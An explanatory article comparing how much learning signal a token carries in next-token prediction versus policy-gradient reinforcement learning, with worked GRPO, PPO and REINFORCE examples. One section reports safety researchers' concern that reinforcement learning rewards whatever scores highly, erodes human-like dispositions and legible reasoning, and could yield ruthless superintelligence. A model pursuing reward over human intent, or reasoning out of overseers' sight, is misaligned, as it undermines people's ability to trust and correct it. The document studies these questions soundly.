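# Training signal per token in next-token prediction and policy-gradient reinforcement learning

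## Why tokens are counted, and what each kind of training does with them

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. A token is the unit of text the model reads and writes, a word or part of a word. Training changes the network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine those probabilities. Developers now train models in two main ways. In next-token prediction, they take existing text and raise the probability of the token that actually follows. Pretraining does this with text mostly from the web, and supervised fine-tuning does it with a smaller set of chosen example answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answer, often thousands of tokens long, and a score for that answer determines whether training raises or lowers the probability of its tokens.

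Developers commonly give the size of both kinds of training in tokens. Whether the two figures can be meaningfully added or divided depends on what a single token does in each kind of training.

### One sentence of existing text

The textbook chapter *Large Language Models* uses the fragment "So long and thanks for all" as an example. If each word is one token, the fragment contains five prediction problems. After "So", the right token is "long"; after "So long", it is "and"; and so on up to "So long and thanks for", where it is "all". The text supplies every answer, so nobody has to label anything.

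At that last position, the chapter's toy version has a vocabulary of only four tokens, and the model gives each a raw score, or logit: 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". Exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the results gives probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. The cross-entropy loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the actual next token. Here that token is "all", so the loss is −ln 0.44, or about 0.82. If the next token had been "that", the loss would have been about 2.5. Each position has its own loss, and training changes the weights to lower the average.

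The input is always the actual text, whatever the model predicted. A model that gave "what" a high probability after "So" still predicts the next token from "So long", a practice known as teacher forcing. Because the whole input exists in advance, the network can compute all five predictions in one parallel pass, with each position blocked from using later tokens. A document of a thousand tokens gives about a thousand losses, each with its own correct answer.

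### One mathematics problem

One problem in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report by the company DeepSeek on its reasoning models, is to find the sum of the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x for a > 1. The answer is (√(4a − 3) − 1)/2. DeepSeek trained on such problems with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a policy-gradient method introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Like other policy-gradient methods, GRPO raises or lowers the probability of tokens the model sampled, in proportion to how good the answer was.

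First the model writes several complete answers, called rollouts, to the same problem. DeepSeek's run used 16 per problem. The model samples one token according to its probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs again to get the next, up to a limit that DeepSeek set at 32,768 tokens and later doubled. The model can generate the rollouts in parallel, but it must generate the tokens within each one in order, because it needs each token as input before it can sample the next.

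Then a program compares each final answer with the known one. In *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), the reward is 1 if the final answer is equivalent to the known one and 0 otherwise, regardless of the reasoning before it. DeepSeek added some reward for correct formatting.

Suppose 4 of the 16 rollouts are correct. The pass rate, the probability that one rollout on this problem is correct, is then roughly 25%. GRPO uses the group's average reward, 0.25, as its baseline, or expected reward. It subtracts the baseline from each rollout's reward and divides the difference by the group's standard deviation, here 0.43. The result, called the advantage, is +1.73 for each correct rollout and −0.58 for each wrong one. Every token in a rollout gets that rollout's advantage, so if a correct rollout has 8,000 tokens, each of them gets +1.73.

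In DeepSeek's printed excerpt, an intermediate version of the model squares both sides, arrives at a fourth-degree equation, breaks off with "Wait, wait" and starts over. If a rollout like that ends in the right expression, training reinforces the abandoned attempt as strongly as the restart. If it ends in a wrong one, training discourages any sound steps along with the rest. Working out which tokens caused the reward is the problem of credit assignment, which GRPO in this form does not address.

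The advantages depend heavily on how many of the 16 succeed:

| Correct rollouts out of 16 | Advantage of each token in a correct rollout | Advantage of each token in a wrong rollout |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 |
| 0 or 16 | 0 | 0 |

Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points to the hard problems at the top of this table, where the few rollouts that find the answer can provide a strong training signal. The bottom row needs a patch. When all rewards are equal the standard deviation is zero and the formula divides zero by zero, an error that Lambert, in *Lecture 4*, of the accompanying course, lists among the common silent bugs. Implementers add a small constant to the denominator, and the advantage comes out as zero. The model has then written 16 rollouts, at DeepSeek's first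 limit as many as 524,288 tokens, and learned nothing from their rewards. (GRPO also includes a penalty for drifting away from an earlier copy of the model, and that penalty still applies.)

Once the rollouts' advantages are computed, the update is much like pretraining. The text is now fixed, so the network can process all its positions in one pass.

Using one advantage per rollout is a design choice. An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second network to estimate the expected reward at every token, which gives each token its own advantage. *DeepSeekMath* dropped that network because it is typically about as large as the model itself and is hard to make accurate at every token when the reward usually arrives only at the last one. The same paper describes a version of GRPO that scores each reasoning step, so that a token's advantage is the sum of the normalized scores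 from that point to the end of the rollout. DeepSeek used the plain version, with a single score for the final answer, for the mathematics problems in *DeepSeek-R1*.

### What a token count measures

Tokens became the usual measure because compute is roughly proportional to them. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight per token, two to run the network forward and four to work backward and calculate how each weight should change. A model with 7 billion weights therefore uses about 42 billion operations per token (somewhat more when the text is long, since every position also draws on all the earlier ones). Anyone who knows a model's size and the number of tokens can estimate the compute needed for training.

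In pretraining, the token count also measures the amount of data. *Large Language Models* gives the size of C4, a filtered crawl of the web, as 156 billion tokens, and that of Dolma, a larger open collection, as three trillion. In reinforcement learning, the token count doesn't measure how much data comes from outside, because the model generates the tokens in its rollouts. *DeepSeekMath* used about 144,000 questions for reinforcement learning, with 64 rollouts for each question in a batch. One pass over all the questions would produce more than nine million rollouts, but the only new material from outside would be the questions and the scores.

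Even as a measure of compute, the token count is rougher for reinforcement learning than for pretraining. Generating each token takes a forward run of the network. In the procedure Lambert describes, the finished rollout then goes through the model that generated it and a frozen reference copy, to record the probabilities each assigns, and finally through the current model for the update. By the rule of thumb, this takes about twelve operations per weight for each rollout token, compared with six for each token of pretraining text. Reusing the same rollouts for several updates raises the figure further. Generation is also slow for the number of operations it involves, because the model produces one token at a time.

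Some tokens use compute but receive no training signal. The model has to process the question, but the question's tokens have no loss in the update (including them by mistake is another of Lambert's silent bugs). Rollouts from an all-correct or all-wrong group also receive almost no signal. The original GRPO formula averages over the length of each rollout, so with equal advantages, a token in a 10,000-token rollout has a tenth of the weight of a token in a 1,000-token one. The signal also varies between pretraining tokens. A token that the model already predicted with probability 0.99 has a loss of 0.01, so the model can learn very little from it.

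### Why people compare the two by size

Interest in the comparison grew as developers moved compute into reinforcement learning. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, an essay on the site of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Toby Ord writes that progress from 2018 to 2023 came from scaling up pretraining, which OpenAI did by a factor of a million between GPT-1 and GPT-4. Since then, he writes, there has been a shift towards large amounts of reinforcement learning on top of a pretrained model. People who worry about how such models will behave argue that next-token prediction on human text produces a model that writes like people and has recognizably human dispositions, good and bad, while reinforcement learning favours whatever gets a high score. On this argument, the human dispositions should largely persist if reinforcement learning makes up a small share of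 training and erode if it makes up a large one.

In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes attributes the competence of today's language models largely to imitation, and that of brains entirely to reinforcement learning. In a later post, *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL* (2026), he guesses that reinforcement learning might take 20% of training compute, or more than 50%, but that even at 50% it might supply only 0.01% of the information that training puts into the model. He takes the fact that models still reason in mostly legible English as further evidence that imitation dominates. This offers only limited reassurance, because Byrnes also expects more reinforcement learning to dilute whatever niceness came from imitation. He says he does not know how fast this will happen, and counts it as a bad sign that a comparatively small amount of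 reinforcement learning has already caused obvious problems. The discussion under another of his posts, *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, includes the argument that if models went on learning in a sealed box for subjective centuries, whatever mechanism selected which new ideas to keep would end up determining everything, and the influence of pretraining would disappear.

*How does Reinforcement Learning Affect Models* (humanityfirst, 2026) rejects the view that reinforcement learning only selects among characters the model already learned from human text, much as supervised fine-tuning does. Its main evidence is that enough reinforcement learning pressure can erode the readability of a model's written reasoning, which selection among human characters alone would not obviously do.

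A reader of Byrnes's 2026 post raised the most serious objection to the whole argument. The reader argued that pretraining fills a model with facts, such as which pastry a particular bakery is known for, and that nearly all of them are irrelevant to whether the model is safe. Goals and habits of reasoning may take very little information to specify and still matter far more, so a tiny share of the information could cause most of the harm. Byrnes broadly agreed, but replied that pretraining shapes goals as well as facts. He had originally claimed in a heading that an hour of computing spent on reinforcement learning contributes far less to capabilities, but by the time of this reply he had reworded it to claim only that the hour conveys far less information.

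Some tokens are also hard to classify. If one company trains a model by reinforcement learning and a second company fine-tunes its own model on the first model's published reasoning, the second company is doing next-token prediction, but on text that no human wrote. Byrnes would count this as reinforcement learning, although in a tally by training method those tokens would fall under next-token prediction.

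### The question, stated precisely

Suppose a developer trains a model on N tokens of text and then on M tokens of rollouts. If a rollout token carries as much learning signal as a text token, M/(N + M) is a fair measure of reinforcement learning's share of the signal. If it doesn't, the token counts are still usable as long as some fixed number k of rollout tokens always carries as much signal as one text token.

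It is hard to tell which value of k is right. Another reader of Byrnes's post objected to its claim that, unless learning rates differ drastically, 0.01% of the information would also mean 0.01% of the change to the weights. The reader pointed out that when a rollout succeeds, training raises the probability of every token in it, much as pretraining would on the same text. This suggests k = 1 as a starting guess. He partly withdrew the objection after realizing that he was comparing one token with another, while Byrnes was comparing a whole rollout with one token. If we count graded events instead, one rollout equals one text token, and k is the number of tokens in the rollout, perhaps a thousand or ten thousand.

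No single rate can hold for every token, because, as the table of advantages shows, the same rollout can have a large advantage or none depending on how the other 15 turned out. The proportions of correct and incorrect rollouts also change during a run. On the 2024 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition, the average pass rate of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning alone after pretraining, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. A fixed k could therefore only be an average over a whole run, and it would be useful only if that average were about the same across models, problems and rollout lengths.

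## The gradient at a single token

If the same text precedes a token in a web page and a token in a rollout, the network outputs the same logits at both positions. Next-token prediction and policy-gradient training each compute a gradient with respect to those logits, which determines the direction each logit should move. Backpropagation then uses this gradient to compute how the weights should change. A few lines of calculus are enough to compare the two logit gradients at a single position.

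A token's probability P is its exponentiated logit divided by the sum of all tokens' exponentiated logits, so its log-probability is its logit minus the logarithm of that sum. The derivative of this log-probability is 1 − P with respect to the token's own logit, and minus the other token's probability with respect to any other token's logit. To make a token more likely, training therefore raises its logit in proportion to 1 − P and lowers every other token's logit in proportion to that other token's probability.

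Lowering the cross-entropy loss makes the observed token more likely, so it pushes the logits by exactly this amount:

push = (1 for the observed token, 0 for all others) − predicted probabilities

Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT*, write the gradient of supervised fine-tuning in this form. For policy gradients, Li (2025), in *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, derives nearly the same expression:

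push = advantage × [(1 for the sampled token, 0 for all others) − predicted probabilities]

When the advantage is negative, the signs flip, so the sampled token's logit falls and all the others rise. The rule is older than language models, and course slides from McGill University (2023) prove it for bandit problems, in which a learner makes one choice and immediately gets a reward.

Neither formula depends on where the token came from. A rollout token with an advantage of +1 pushes the logits exactly as the same token in a web page would, which is why the starting guess is k = 1. But the two cases differ in how the tokens are chosen. In existing text, every token has a multiplier of +1, and the model learns from the author's choice of tokens. In a rollout, the model samples tokens from its own probabilities, so if they all had the same advantage, the pushes would cancel on average. What the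 model learns from a rollout therefore comes from differences in advantage between tokens.

### Four tokens, one of them correct

Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05 to four possible tokens, and the fourth is correct. If that token comes next in the training text, the negative gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the logits is (−0.50, −0.30, −0.15, +0.95).

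Now suppose the model samples a one-token answer and receives a reward of 1 for the fourth token and 0 for any other. The expected reward is 0.05. The table shows the gradient from each possible sample, first without a baseline and then with the expected reward as the baseline.

| Sampled token | Chance | Push without a baseline | Push with a baseline of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | none | (−0.025, +0.015, +0.0075, +0.0025) |
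| Second | 30% | none | (+0.025, −0.035, +0.0075, +0.0025) |
| Third | 15% | none | (+0.025, +0.015, −0.0425, +0.0025) |
| Fourth | 5% | (−0.50, −0.30, −0.15, +0.95) | (−0.475, −0.285, −0.1425, +0.9025) |
| Average | | (−0.025, −0.015, −0.0075, +0.0475) | (−0.025, −0.015, −0.0075, +0.0475) |

The average policy-gradient push is exactly 0.05 times the cross-entropy push, with or without a baseline. A lemma in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2026) provides a check, since it gives the expected push on a token's logit as the token's probability times its advantage. This is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 for the fourth token and 0.50 × (−0.05) = −0.025 for the first.

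Without a baseline, the 95% of samples that are wrong produce no update. Adding a baseline makes them produce one, but it helps very little. When the model samples the first token, that token's logit falls, and the logit of the second token, which is also wrong, rises six times as much as the correct token's. A wrong sample is evidence only against the token sampled, so the update favours the alternatives that already had higher probability. About 95% of the average increase in the correct token's logit still comes from the 5% of samples that are correct.

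With GRPO, 44% of groups of 16 would contain no correct sample here and would give no update.

### Why the factor is the probability

The 0.05 comes from the fact that the gradient of p, the probability of the correct token, is p times the gradient of log p. In *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, Davis and Recht (2025) call this identity trivial. Reinforcement learning follows the gradient of p, because p is the expected reward in the example, while cross-entropy training follows the gradient of log p.

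The two objectives weight the same increase in a token's probability differently. Raising the probability from 0.05 to 0.06 adds 0.01 to the expected reward, and so does raising it from 0.50 to 0.51. The first step increases log p by 0.18 and the second by 0.02, so cross-entropy gives about nine times as much weight to the increase for the unlikely token.

Davis and Recht also describe an impractical way to do supervised learning by trial and error. The model samples until it produces the label, then trains on that sample alone. On average, the result is the ordinary supervised update. If the label has probability p = 0.05, this takes 20 samples on average, and if p is one in a million, it takes a million. Next-token prediction avoids this sampling because the text already contains the right token.

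The same algebra applies to a whole problem if p is the pass rate. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) expands log p as

log p = −(1 − p) − (1 − p)²/2 − (1 − p)³/3 − …

and shows that standard reinforcement learning keeps only the first term. The k-th term contains the probability that k independent rollouts all fail, so the later terms matter most on problems the model rarely solves. The paper's method recovers more of them by adding up the gradients of the successful rollouts and dividing by the number of successes, where the standard method divides by the number of rollouts. With more rollouts, this comes closer to the gradient of log p. It still gives no update when every rollout fails.

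GRPO is somewhere in between. Davis and Recht show that, for large groups, dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards multiplies the gradient of p by 1/√(p(1 − p)). For a one-token answer, the average push on the correct token's logit is then:

| Probability of the correct token | Cross-entropy | Policy gradient, reward 0 or 1 | GRPO, large groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.032 |
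| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.048 | 0.22 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.048 | 0.22 |

The ratio of the cross-entropy gradient to the GRPO gradient falls from about 32 to 1 at the top of the table to less than 1 to 4 at the bottom. Even in the simplest case, with one token and no noise, k therefore depends on how likely the model already was to be right. If the ratio were always ten to one, k would be ten, and a developer could make up the difference with a larger learning rate for GRPO.

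### One observed token is not a distribution

Text gives the model one observed token at each position. People sometimes say that it gives a full probability distribution to match, in contrast to the single number from a rollout, but this overstates what text provides. Cross-entropy pushes every logit in the vocabulary, but in the example the pushes of −0.50, −0.30 and −0.15 are just the model's own predicted probabilities with a minus sign. The observed token contains no information about whether the first of these three tokens would have been a better continuation than the second.

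The push reflects the true distribution only when averaged over many examples. Suppose that in contexts like this one, people continue with the four tokens 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the time. The average push over many such contexts is the actual frequencies minus the predicted ones, or (−0.10, 0, +0.05, +0.05). A long context rarely occurs twice word for word, so in practice this averaging happens across similar contexts, through the weights they share.

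The push from a single token is much larger than that average. When the fourth token occurs, its logit gets a push of +0.95, although the average is +0.05. If the token occurred 5% of the time, as the model predicts, the average would be zero, but its logit would still get a push of +0.95 each time it occurred. A large gradient at one token is therefore poor evidence that the model has much to learn there.

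Li, He and colleagues see this as a practical problem in supervised fine-tuning. Language usually allows several good continuations, and a single example answer mixes essential reasoning with interchangeable wording and occasional errors. Cross-entropy makes its strongest corrections when the model gives the observed token a low probability, whether that token teaches the model something valuable or the model simply preferred an equally good alternative.

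A teacher model can supply the whole target distribution. If it gives the four tokens probabilities of 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10, a student trained to match them gets the push (−0.10, 0, +0.05, +0.05) from a single position. This requires the teacher's probabilities, which it can provide when it scores a student's rollouts. If the teacher provides only text, the student again gets one target token per position. *Distill Where You Fail* (2026) notes that fine-tuning on such text gives every teacher token the same positive credit.

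### Where each kind of training stops

The average cross-entropy gradient is zero when the predicted probabilities equal the frequencies in the text. Equivalently, *NFT* (2025) describes maximum-likelihood training as minimizing the KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are, between the data and the model. If people choose one phrasing 30% of the time and another 70%, a model that fits the text well will use them at the same rates, however long training continues.

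Reward maximization has no such stopping point. Suppose the first phrasing earns a reward of 1 and the second 0.9, and the model starts at 0.30 and 0.70. The expected reward is 0.93, so the advantages are +0.07 and −0.03, and the average pushes on the two logits are +0.021 and −0.021. Training goes on moving probability to the first phrasing until the second has practically none. (GRPO's drift penalty halts this sooner.)

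Rewarding correct tokens equally doesn't preserve their frequencies either. Suppose the first two tokens in the four-token example are both correct. The expected reward is then 0.80, and the average pushes on their logits are +0.10 and +0.06, so the token that was already more likely gains more. Once the two tokens share all the probability, every split between them earns the same reward, so the gradient doesn't restore the original proportions. Davis and Recht reach the same conclusion for whole answers. Under any of the rescalings of p they consider, the optimum is a total probability of 1 on the set of correct answers. They add that the log p objective can't naturally be interpreted as maximum likelihood when a problem has more than one correct answer. Optimizing log p therefore makes reinforcement learning weight hard problems more like pretraining does, but it doesn't make the model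 reproduce the mix of answers that people write.

In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) produced both end points in one experiment. They trained small transformers to find the parity of 50 bits, which is the product of fifty values of +1 or −1. A quarter of the training sequences showed the product being computed one bit at a time, and the rest gave only the final answer. After next-token training, the models sampled the long form about a quarter of the time and got it right. The rest of the time they gave a short answer that was correct about half the time, so their overall accuracy was about 62.5%.

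When the models always took their most probable token, they wrote long answers only if the long form made up more than about a third of the data. Otherwise they wrote short answers and did no better than chance. The threshold follows from matching the frequencies in the data. The first token of a long answer is the first input bit, and a random short answer agrees with that bit half the time. If the long form has share s, then after writing that token the model is more likely to continue than to stop only if s > (1 − s)/2, or s > 1/3.

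The researchers then switched to reinforcement learning with a reward for the correct final token. Long answers succeeded far more often than short ones, so training favoured them. Accuracy rose to 100% and answer length rose from 1 token to 50, after a tiny fraction of the number of sequences used in pretraining. The task is artificial, the training data had to contain the long form already, and runs that switched to reinforcement learning too early sometimes failed. Still, the experiment clearly shows a few rollouts overturning a proportion that millions of text sequences had established. This is hard to express with any k, because more of the same text would have pushed the model back towards the original quarter.

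The difference in end points comes from the reward, so a developer can remove it by choosing a different reward. In *SanSi* (2026), a model chooses among several options. With a reward of 1 or 0, it would do best to put all its probability on one option. The method lowers the reward by the probability that the model gave to the sampled option, so more confident choices are rewarded less. On average, the policy gradient then reduces the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the target distribution, so the model does best by matching that distribution.

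In three pairs of runs, accuracy was 71.6% to 71.7% with this reward and 71.3% to 72.6% with supervised training. The calibration error, which measures the gap between confidence and accuracy, was lower with the reward in all three pairs. Three pairs are too few to settle which method is better, but they show that reinforcement learning can come close to the supervised result when the reward has the same target.

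### Supervised training as a special case of policy gradient

Because the formulas are so similar, several papers describe supervised training as a kind of policy gradient. In *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning*, for example, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) take the tokens from a fixed dataset and set every advantage to 1. This gives the cross-entropy gradient, but it drops the requirement that the model sample its own tokens. They say that their own variant, which uses a technique from PPO to limit the size of updates, is not a policy-gradient method.

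One can also keep the sampling and change the reward. *Diversity or Precision?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that next-token training is a policy gradient with a reward of 1/P for the observed token and 0 for any other. In the four-token example, the reward for the correct token would be 20. The model samples that token 5% of the time, and 0.05 × 20 = 1, so the average gradient equals the full cross-entropy gradient. The equivalence requires each token to be a complete episode, with a reward that depends on nothing later, and the derivation treats the reward as a constant although it contains the model's own probability. The preceding tokens also come from the corpus, even if we imagine the model sampling the next one. Li, He and colleagues stress this last condition in their own version.

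Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, apply the same rewriting to complete example answers as a "theoretical lens". They attribute unstable training and poor generalization to the 1/P weight, and cancel it by multiplying each token's loss by the probability the model gave that token. In the four-token example, this gives the average policy-gradient push, (−0.025, −0.015, −0.0075, +0.0475), without any sampling.

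Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model, on 100,000 worked solutions raised its average score on five mathematics benchmarks from 15.9% to 18.0% with the ordinary loss and to 31.6% with the modified one. On LLaMA-3.2-3B, which started at 1.2%, the two methods reached 3.2% and 4.7%. Smaller updates on unlikely tokens can therefore improve learning, at least in a model that has already learned a good deal. At the start of pretraining, the same change would severely impair learning, because an untrained model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives the right token a probability of about 0.00001.

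*GFT* (2026) draws a stronger conclusion from the rewriting, describing supervised fine-tuning as reinforcement learning with an extremely sparse reward and high variance. This description fits the imaginary procedure, in which the model samples until it reproduces the example answer exactly. If the answer has 100 tokens and the model gives each a probability of one half, it would succeed about once in 10³⁰ attempts. Actual fine-tuning takes the answer from the dataset and computes a gradient at all 100 positions, so it has neither the sparse reward nor the variance that comes from waiting for a match.

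Reinforcement learning on long answers violates the condition that an episode is one token long more seriously than any other condition. In an 8,000-token rollout, the first sampled token changes the context for the other 7,999, and its advantage depends on all of them.

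## Variance and credit assignment over a long rollout

Policy-gradient training has to turn one reward into an adjustment for thousands of sampled tokens. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, gave the basic rule, which he called REINFORCE. He first proved it for a network that gets a reward after every choice, then extended it to a network that makes a series of choices and gets a single reward at the end. For a rollout of T tokens, the rule is

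update = (reward − baseline) × (push from token 1 + push from token 2 + … + push from token T)

The update uses the gradient of each sampled token's log-probability, given the text before it. Its average over many rollouts is proportional to the gradient of the expected reward. GRPO follows the same rule, except that it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards.

The rule is correct on average, but the update from a single rollout can be far from that average. In early simulations, Williams found that the version with one final reward learned especially slowly. He was not surprised, since this version works by "spreading credit or blame uniformly over all past times".

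### Where the noise comes from

If the model gives a token a probability of 0.3, that token's logit gets a push of +0.7 in 30% of samples and −0.3 in the other 70%, which averages to 0.21 − 0.21 = 0. The same holds for every other logit and, through backpropagation, for every weight. Subtracting a baseline changes the update by a constant multiple of these pushes, which also averages to zero, so the average update stays the same, as in the four-token example.

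Subtracting a baseline only works if the baseline doesn't depend on the token being evaluated. GRPO slightly violates this condition because its baseline, the group's average reward, includes the rollout's own reward. With 16 rollouts, this makes the average update one sixteenth smaller without changing its direction, ignoring GRPO's division by the standard deviation. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (Xu and Ding, 2025) describes a leave-one-out baseline, which avoids the problem by averaging only the other 15 rewards.

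A baseline removes a lot of noise on easy problems but almost none on hard ones. With rewards of 0 and 1 and a pass rate of p, the average squared multiplier is p without a baseline and p(1 − p) with the pass rate as the baseline. At a pass rate of 99%, the baseline reduces this from 0.99 to about 0.01. At a pass rate of 1%, it is about 0.01 either way.

The zero average also explains why noise grows with length. The next token's push averages zero whatever the earlier tokens were, so the pushes at any two positions are uncorrelated and their variances add. Doubling the length of a rollout therefore roughly doubles the variance of the sum. This is only approximate once the sum is multiplied by the advantage, because the reward depends on some of the tokens, but it is close when most tokens have little effect on the reward. *Think, then Score* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment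 in which the variance of GRPO's gradient grew with sequence length.

T here is best read as the number of uncertain tokens. With two options at 50% each, the average squared length of the push on the logits is 0.5, but with options at 99% and 1% it is only 0.02. A long rollout of mostly predictable tokens is therefore much less noisy than you would expect from its length. GRPO's division by rollout length doesn't reduce the noise relative to the signal, because it shrinks both by the same factor.

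### A thousand choices, one of which matters

Suppose a rollout consists of 1,000 independent choices between A and B. Each choice has its own parameter, the logit for A, and the model initially picks A or B with equal probability. One of the choices determines the reward, which is 1 if that choice is A and 0 if it is B. The other 999 have no effect on the reward. The baseline is 0.5.

For a two-way choice like this, Williams's rule moves each parameter by (reward − 0.5) × (choice − 0.5), where A counts as 1 and B as 0. Both factors are either +0.5 or −0.5, so every parameter moves up or down by 0.25. At the decisive position, the parameter always moves up, because both factors are positive if the model chose A and negative if it chose B. At each of the other 999 positions, the parameter moves up or down with equal probability.

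The signal is therefore 0.25. The 999 random movements have a combined length of 0.25 × √999, or about 7.9, which is 32 times the signal. Averaging over N rollouts divides this noise by √N, so it takes about 1,000 rollouts to reduce the noise to the size of the signal.

In this example the noise does little harm, because each irrelevant choice has its own parameter. In a language model, all tokens share the same weights, so random updates from irrelevant tokens also disturb the model's choice at the decisive token. The developer then has to average over more rollouts or take smaller steps.

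Now suppose that the model instead learns by imitation from successful demonstrations. The decisive choice is always A, and whoever wrote the demonstrations made the other 999 choices by tossing a coin. The cross-entropy push on each parameter is the choice minus 0.5. It is always +0.5 at the decisive position, and +0.5 or −0.5 at random everywhere else. The signal is 0.5 and the noise is 0.5 × √999, so the ratio is again 32 and it again takes about 1,000 demonstrations to bring them level. Every token has its own loss and its own correct answer, but 999 of the 1,000 answers have nothing to do with the task. (If the writers had favoured A at some of those positions, the model would have learned their habit, which also has nothing to do with the reward.)

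Suppose instead that every choice matters, and the reward is the fraction of the 1,000 choices that are A. A perfect demonstration pushes all 1,000 parameters in the right direction, without noise. In reinforcement learning, each choice changes the reward by only 0.001, and random variation in the other 999 choices obscures its effect. It still takes about 1,000 rollouts for the noise to fall to the size of the signal. The number of rollout tokens worth one text token, k, is therefore about 1 in the first task and at least 1,000 in the second, although the model, its starting probabilities and the rollout length are the same.

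A worked solution in mathematics falls in between, since some of its tokens are essential to the argument and many could be replaced by other wording. Outcome rewards can still work on long rollouts despite the noise. In *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used only outcome rewards to train models of 4 billion and 30 billion weights that alternate between writing text and running code. They report scores of 96.7% and 99.2% on AIME 2025. Both models could already reason well and had been through supervised fine-tuning on a teacher's solutions.

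### Groups with no signal

The 1,000-choice example has a pass rate of 50%, which is the best case for GRPO. The probability that all G rollouts in a group succeed or all fail, so that the group gives no signal, is

p^G + (1 − p)^G

| Pass rate | No signal with 16 rollouts | No signal with 64 rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98% | 94% |
| 1% or 99% | 85% | 53% |
| 10% or 90% | 19% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 0.003% | practically never |

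At a pass rate of 1%, increasing the group size from 16 to 64 rollouts makes a group about three times as likely to give a signal, but it takes four times as many tokens.

Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let Gains FADE*, derive the gradient for a whole group. Without the division by the standard deviation, it is G × p(1 − p) times the difference between the average push from the successes and the average push from the failures, where G is the group size and p is the pass rate. The factor p(1 − p) is largest at a pass rate of 50%. Before training a 32-billion-weight model on programming problems, they removed easy ones to bring the initial pass rate to about 50%. In their experiments, giving more weight to hard problems made updates noisier but also more informative, which shows why developers don't keep only to problems of medium difficulty.

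Another remedy is dynamic sampling, which keeps generating rollouts until it has groups with mixed results. At a 1% pass rate, it would need about 6.7 groups of 16, or 108 rollouts, per usable group. At 8,000 tokens per rollout, that is about 860,000 tokens, of which 128,000 enter the update.

Xu and Ding generate one rollout at a time for each problem instead of a group. Their method keeps a running estimate of each problem's pass rate and uses it as the baseline, discounting old results faster when the model has changed more. It chooses problems near a 50% pass rate more often and normalizes advantages over the whole batch. Qwen3-8B trained this way scored on average 3.4 percentage points higher than with GRPO on five difficult mathematics benchmarks. In a simulation of tasks with very uneven running times, the method processed rollouts 4.35 times as fast, because no rollout had to wait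 for the slowest in its group.

This lets a single rollout produce an update, but, as in the four-token example, nearly all the signal on a hard problem still comes from the few rollouts that succeed. The estimate also needs some initial rollouts for every problem and is useful only if training returns to the same problems.

### Value networks

Even in a mixed group, every token in a rollout gets the same advantage. PPO has a second network, the value network, which estimates the expected reward, so a token's advantage can instead be the change in that estimate from just before the token to just after it.

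In the 1,000-choice example, a perfect value network estimates 0.5 until the decisive choice and 1 or 0 from then on. The advantage is therefore zero at the other 999 positions and +0.5 or −0.5 at the decisive one, so a single rollout gives exactly the right direction for the update.

Real value networks fall far short of this. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) tested one in *VinePPO*, using DeepSeekMath 7B on competition mathematics. They estimated the true value of a partial solution by having the model complete it 256 times and taking the share of correct answers. The proportion of the network's estimates within 0.05 of this value started low and rose to 65% over training. For most of the run, the network identified the best of five possible next steps at close to chance level. Its estimates were also less accurate towards the end of a solution, possibly because early steps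 resemble the training data more closely.

The same network looked well trained by a standard measure, as it explained 70% to 90% of the variance in rewards. A network can predict rewards quite well by recognizing which problems are easy, and still be unable to tell which step of a solution helped.

If PPO subtracts the estimate from the actual final reward, an error in the estimate only adds noise, because the estimate depends on nothing after the token in question. Errors can push the average update in the wrong direction if PPO instead uses the change between two estimates. The second method removes more noise, so developers have to trade noise against bias.

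The value network also adds memory and compute. Kazemnejad and colleagues put its memory at 112 GB for a model with 7 billion weights, which doubles the total. It needs one forward run to make its estimates, and a forward and backward run for its training. If it is as large as the model, the rule of thumb gives eight operations per weight for each rollout token, on top of the roughly twelve needed without it.

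### Rewards for intermediate steps

A developer can also collect feedback on individual steps. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) distinguishes outcome supervision, where the learner sees every step of a rollout but only the final result has a label, from process supervision, where each step has a label. With outcome supervision, the only evidence that a step is bad is that rollouts containing it succeed less often. If a mistake lowers the chance of success from 50% to 45%, it takes about 800 rollouts with the mistake and 800 without it for the difference to reach twice its standard error, whereas a reliable label on that step would identify the mistake in one rollout.

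*Let's Verify Step by Step (2023)* compared step labels with outcome labels for training reward models, which score solutions. A large reward model provided the step labels in place of human graders. The researchers trained smaller reward models on 1 to 200 solutions per problem and tested how well each could pick a correct solution out of 500. Models trained on step labels did better at every amount of data, whether the outcome labels came from the large reward model or from checking the final answer.

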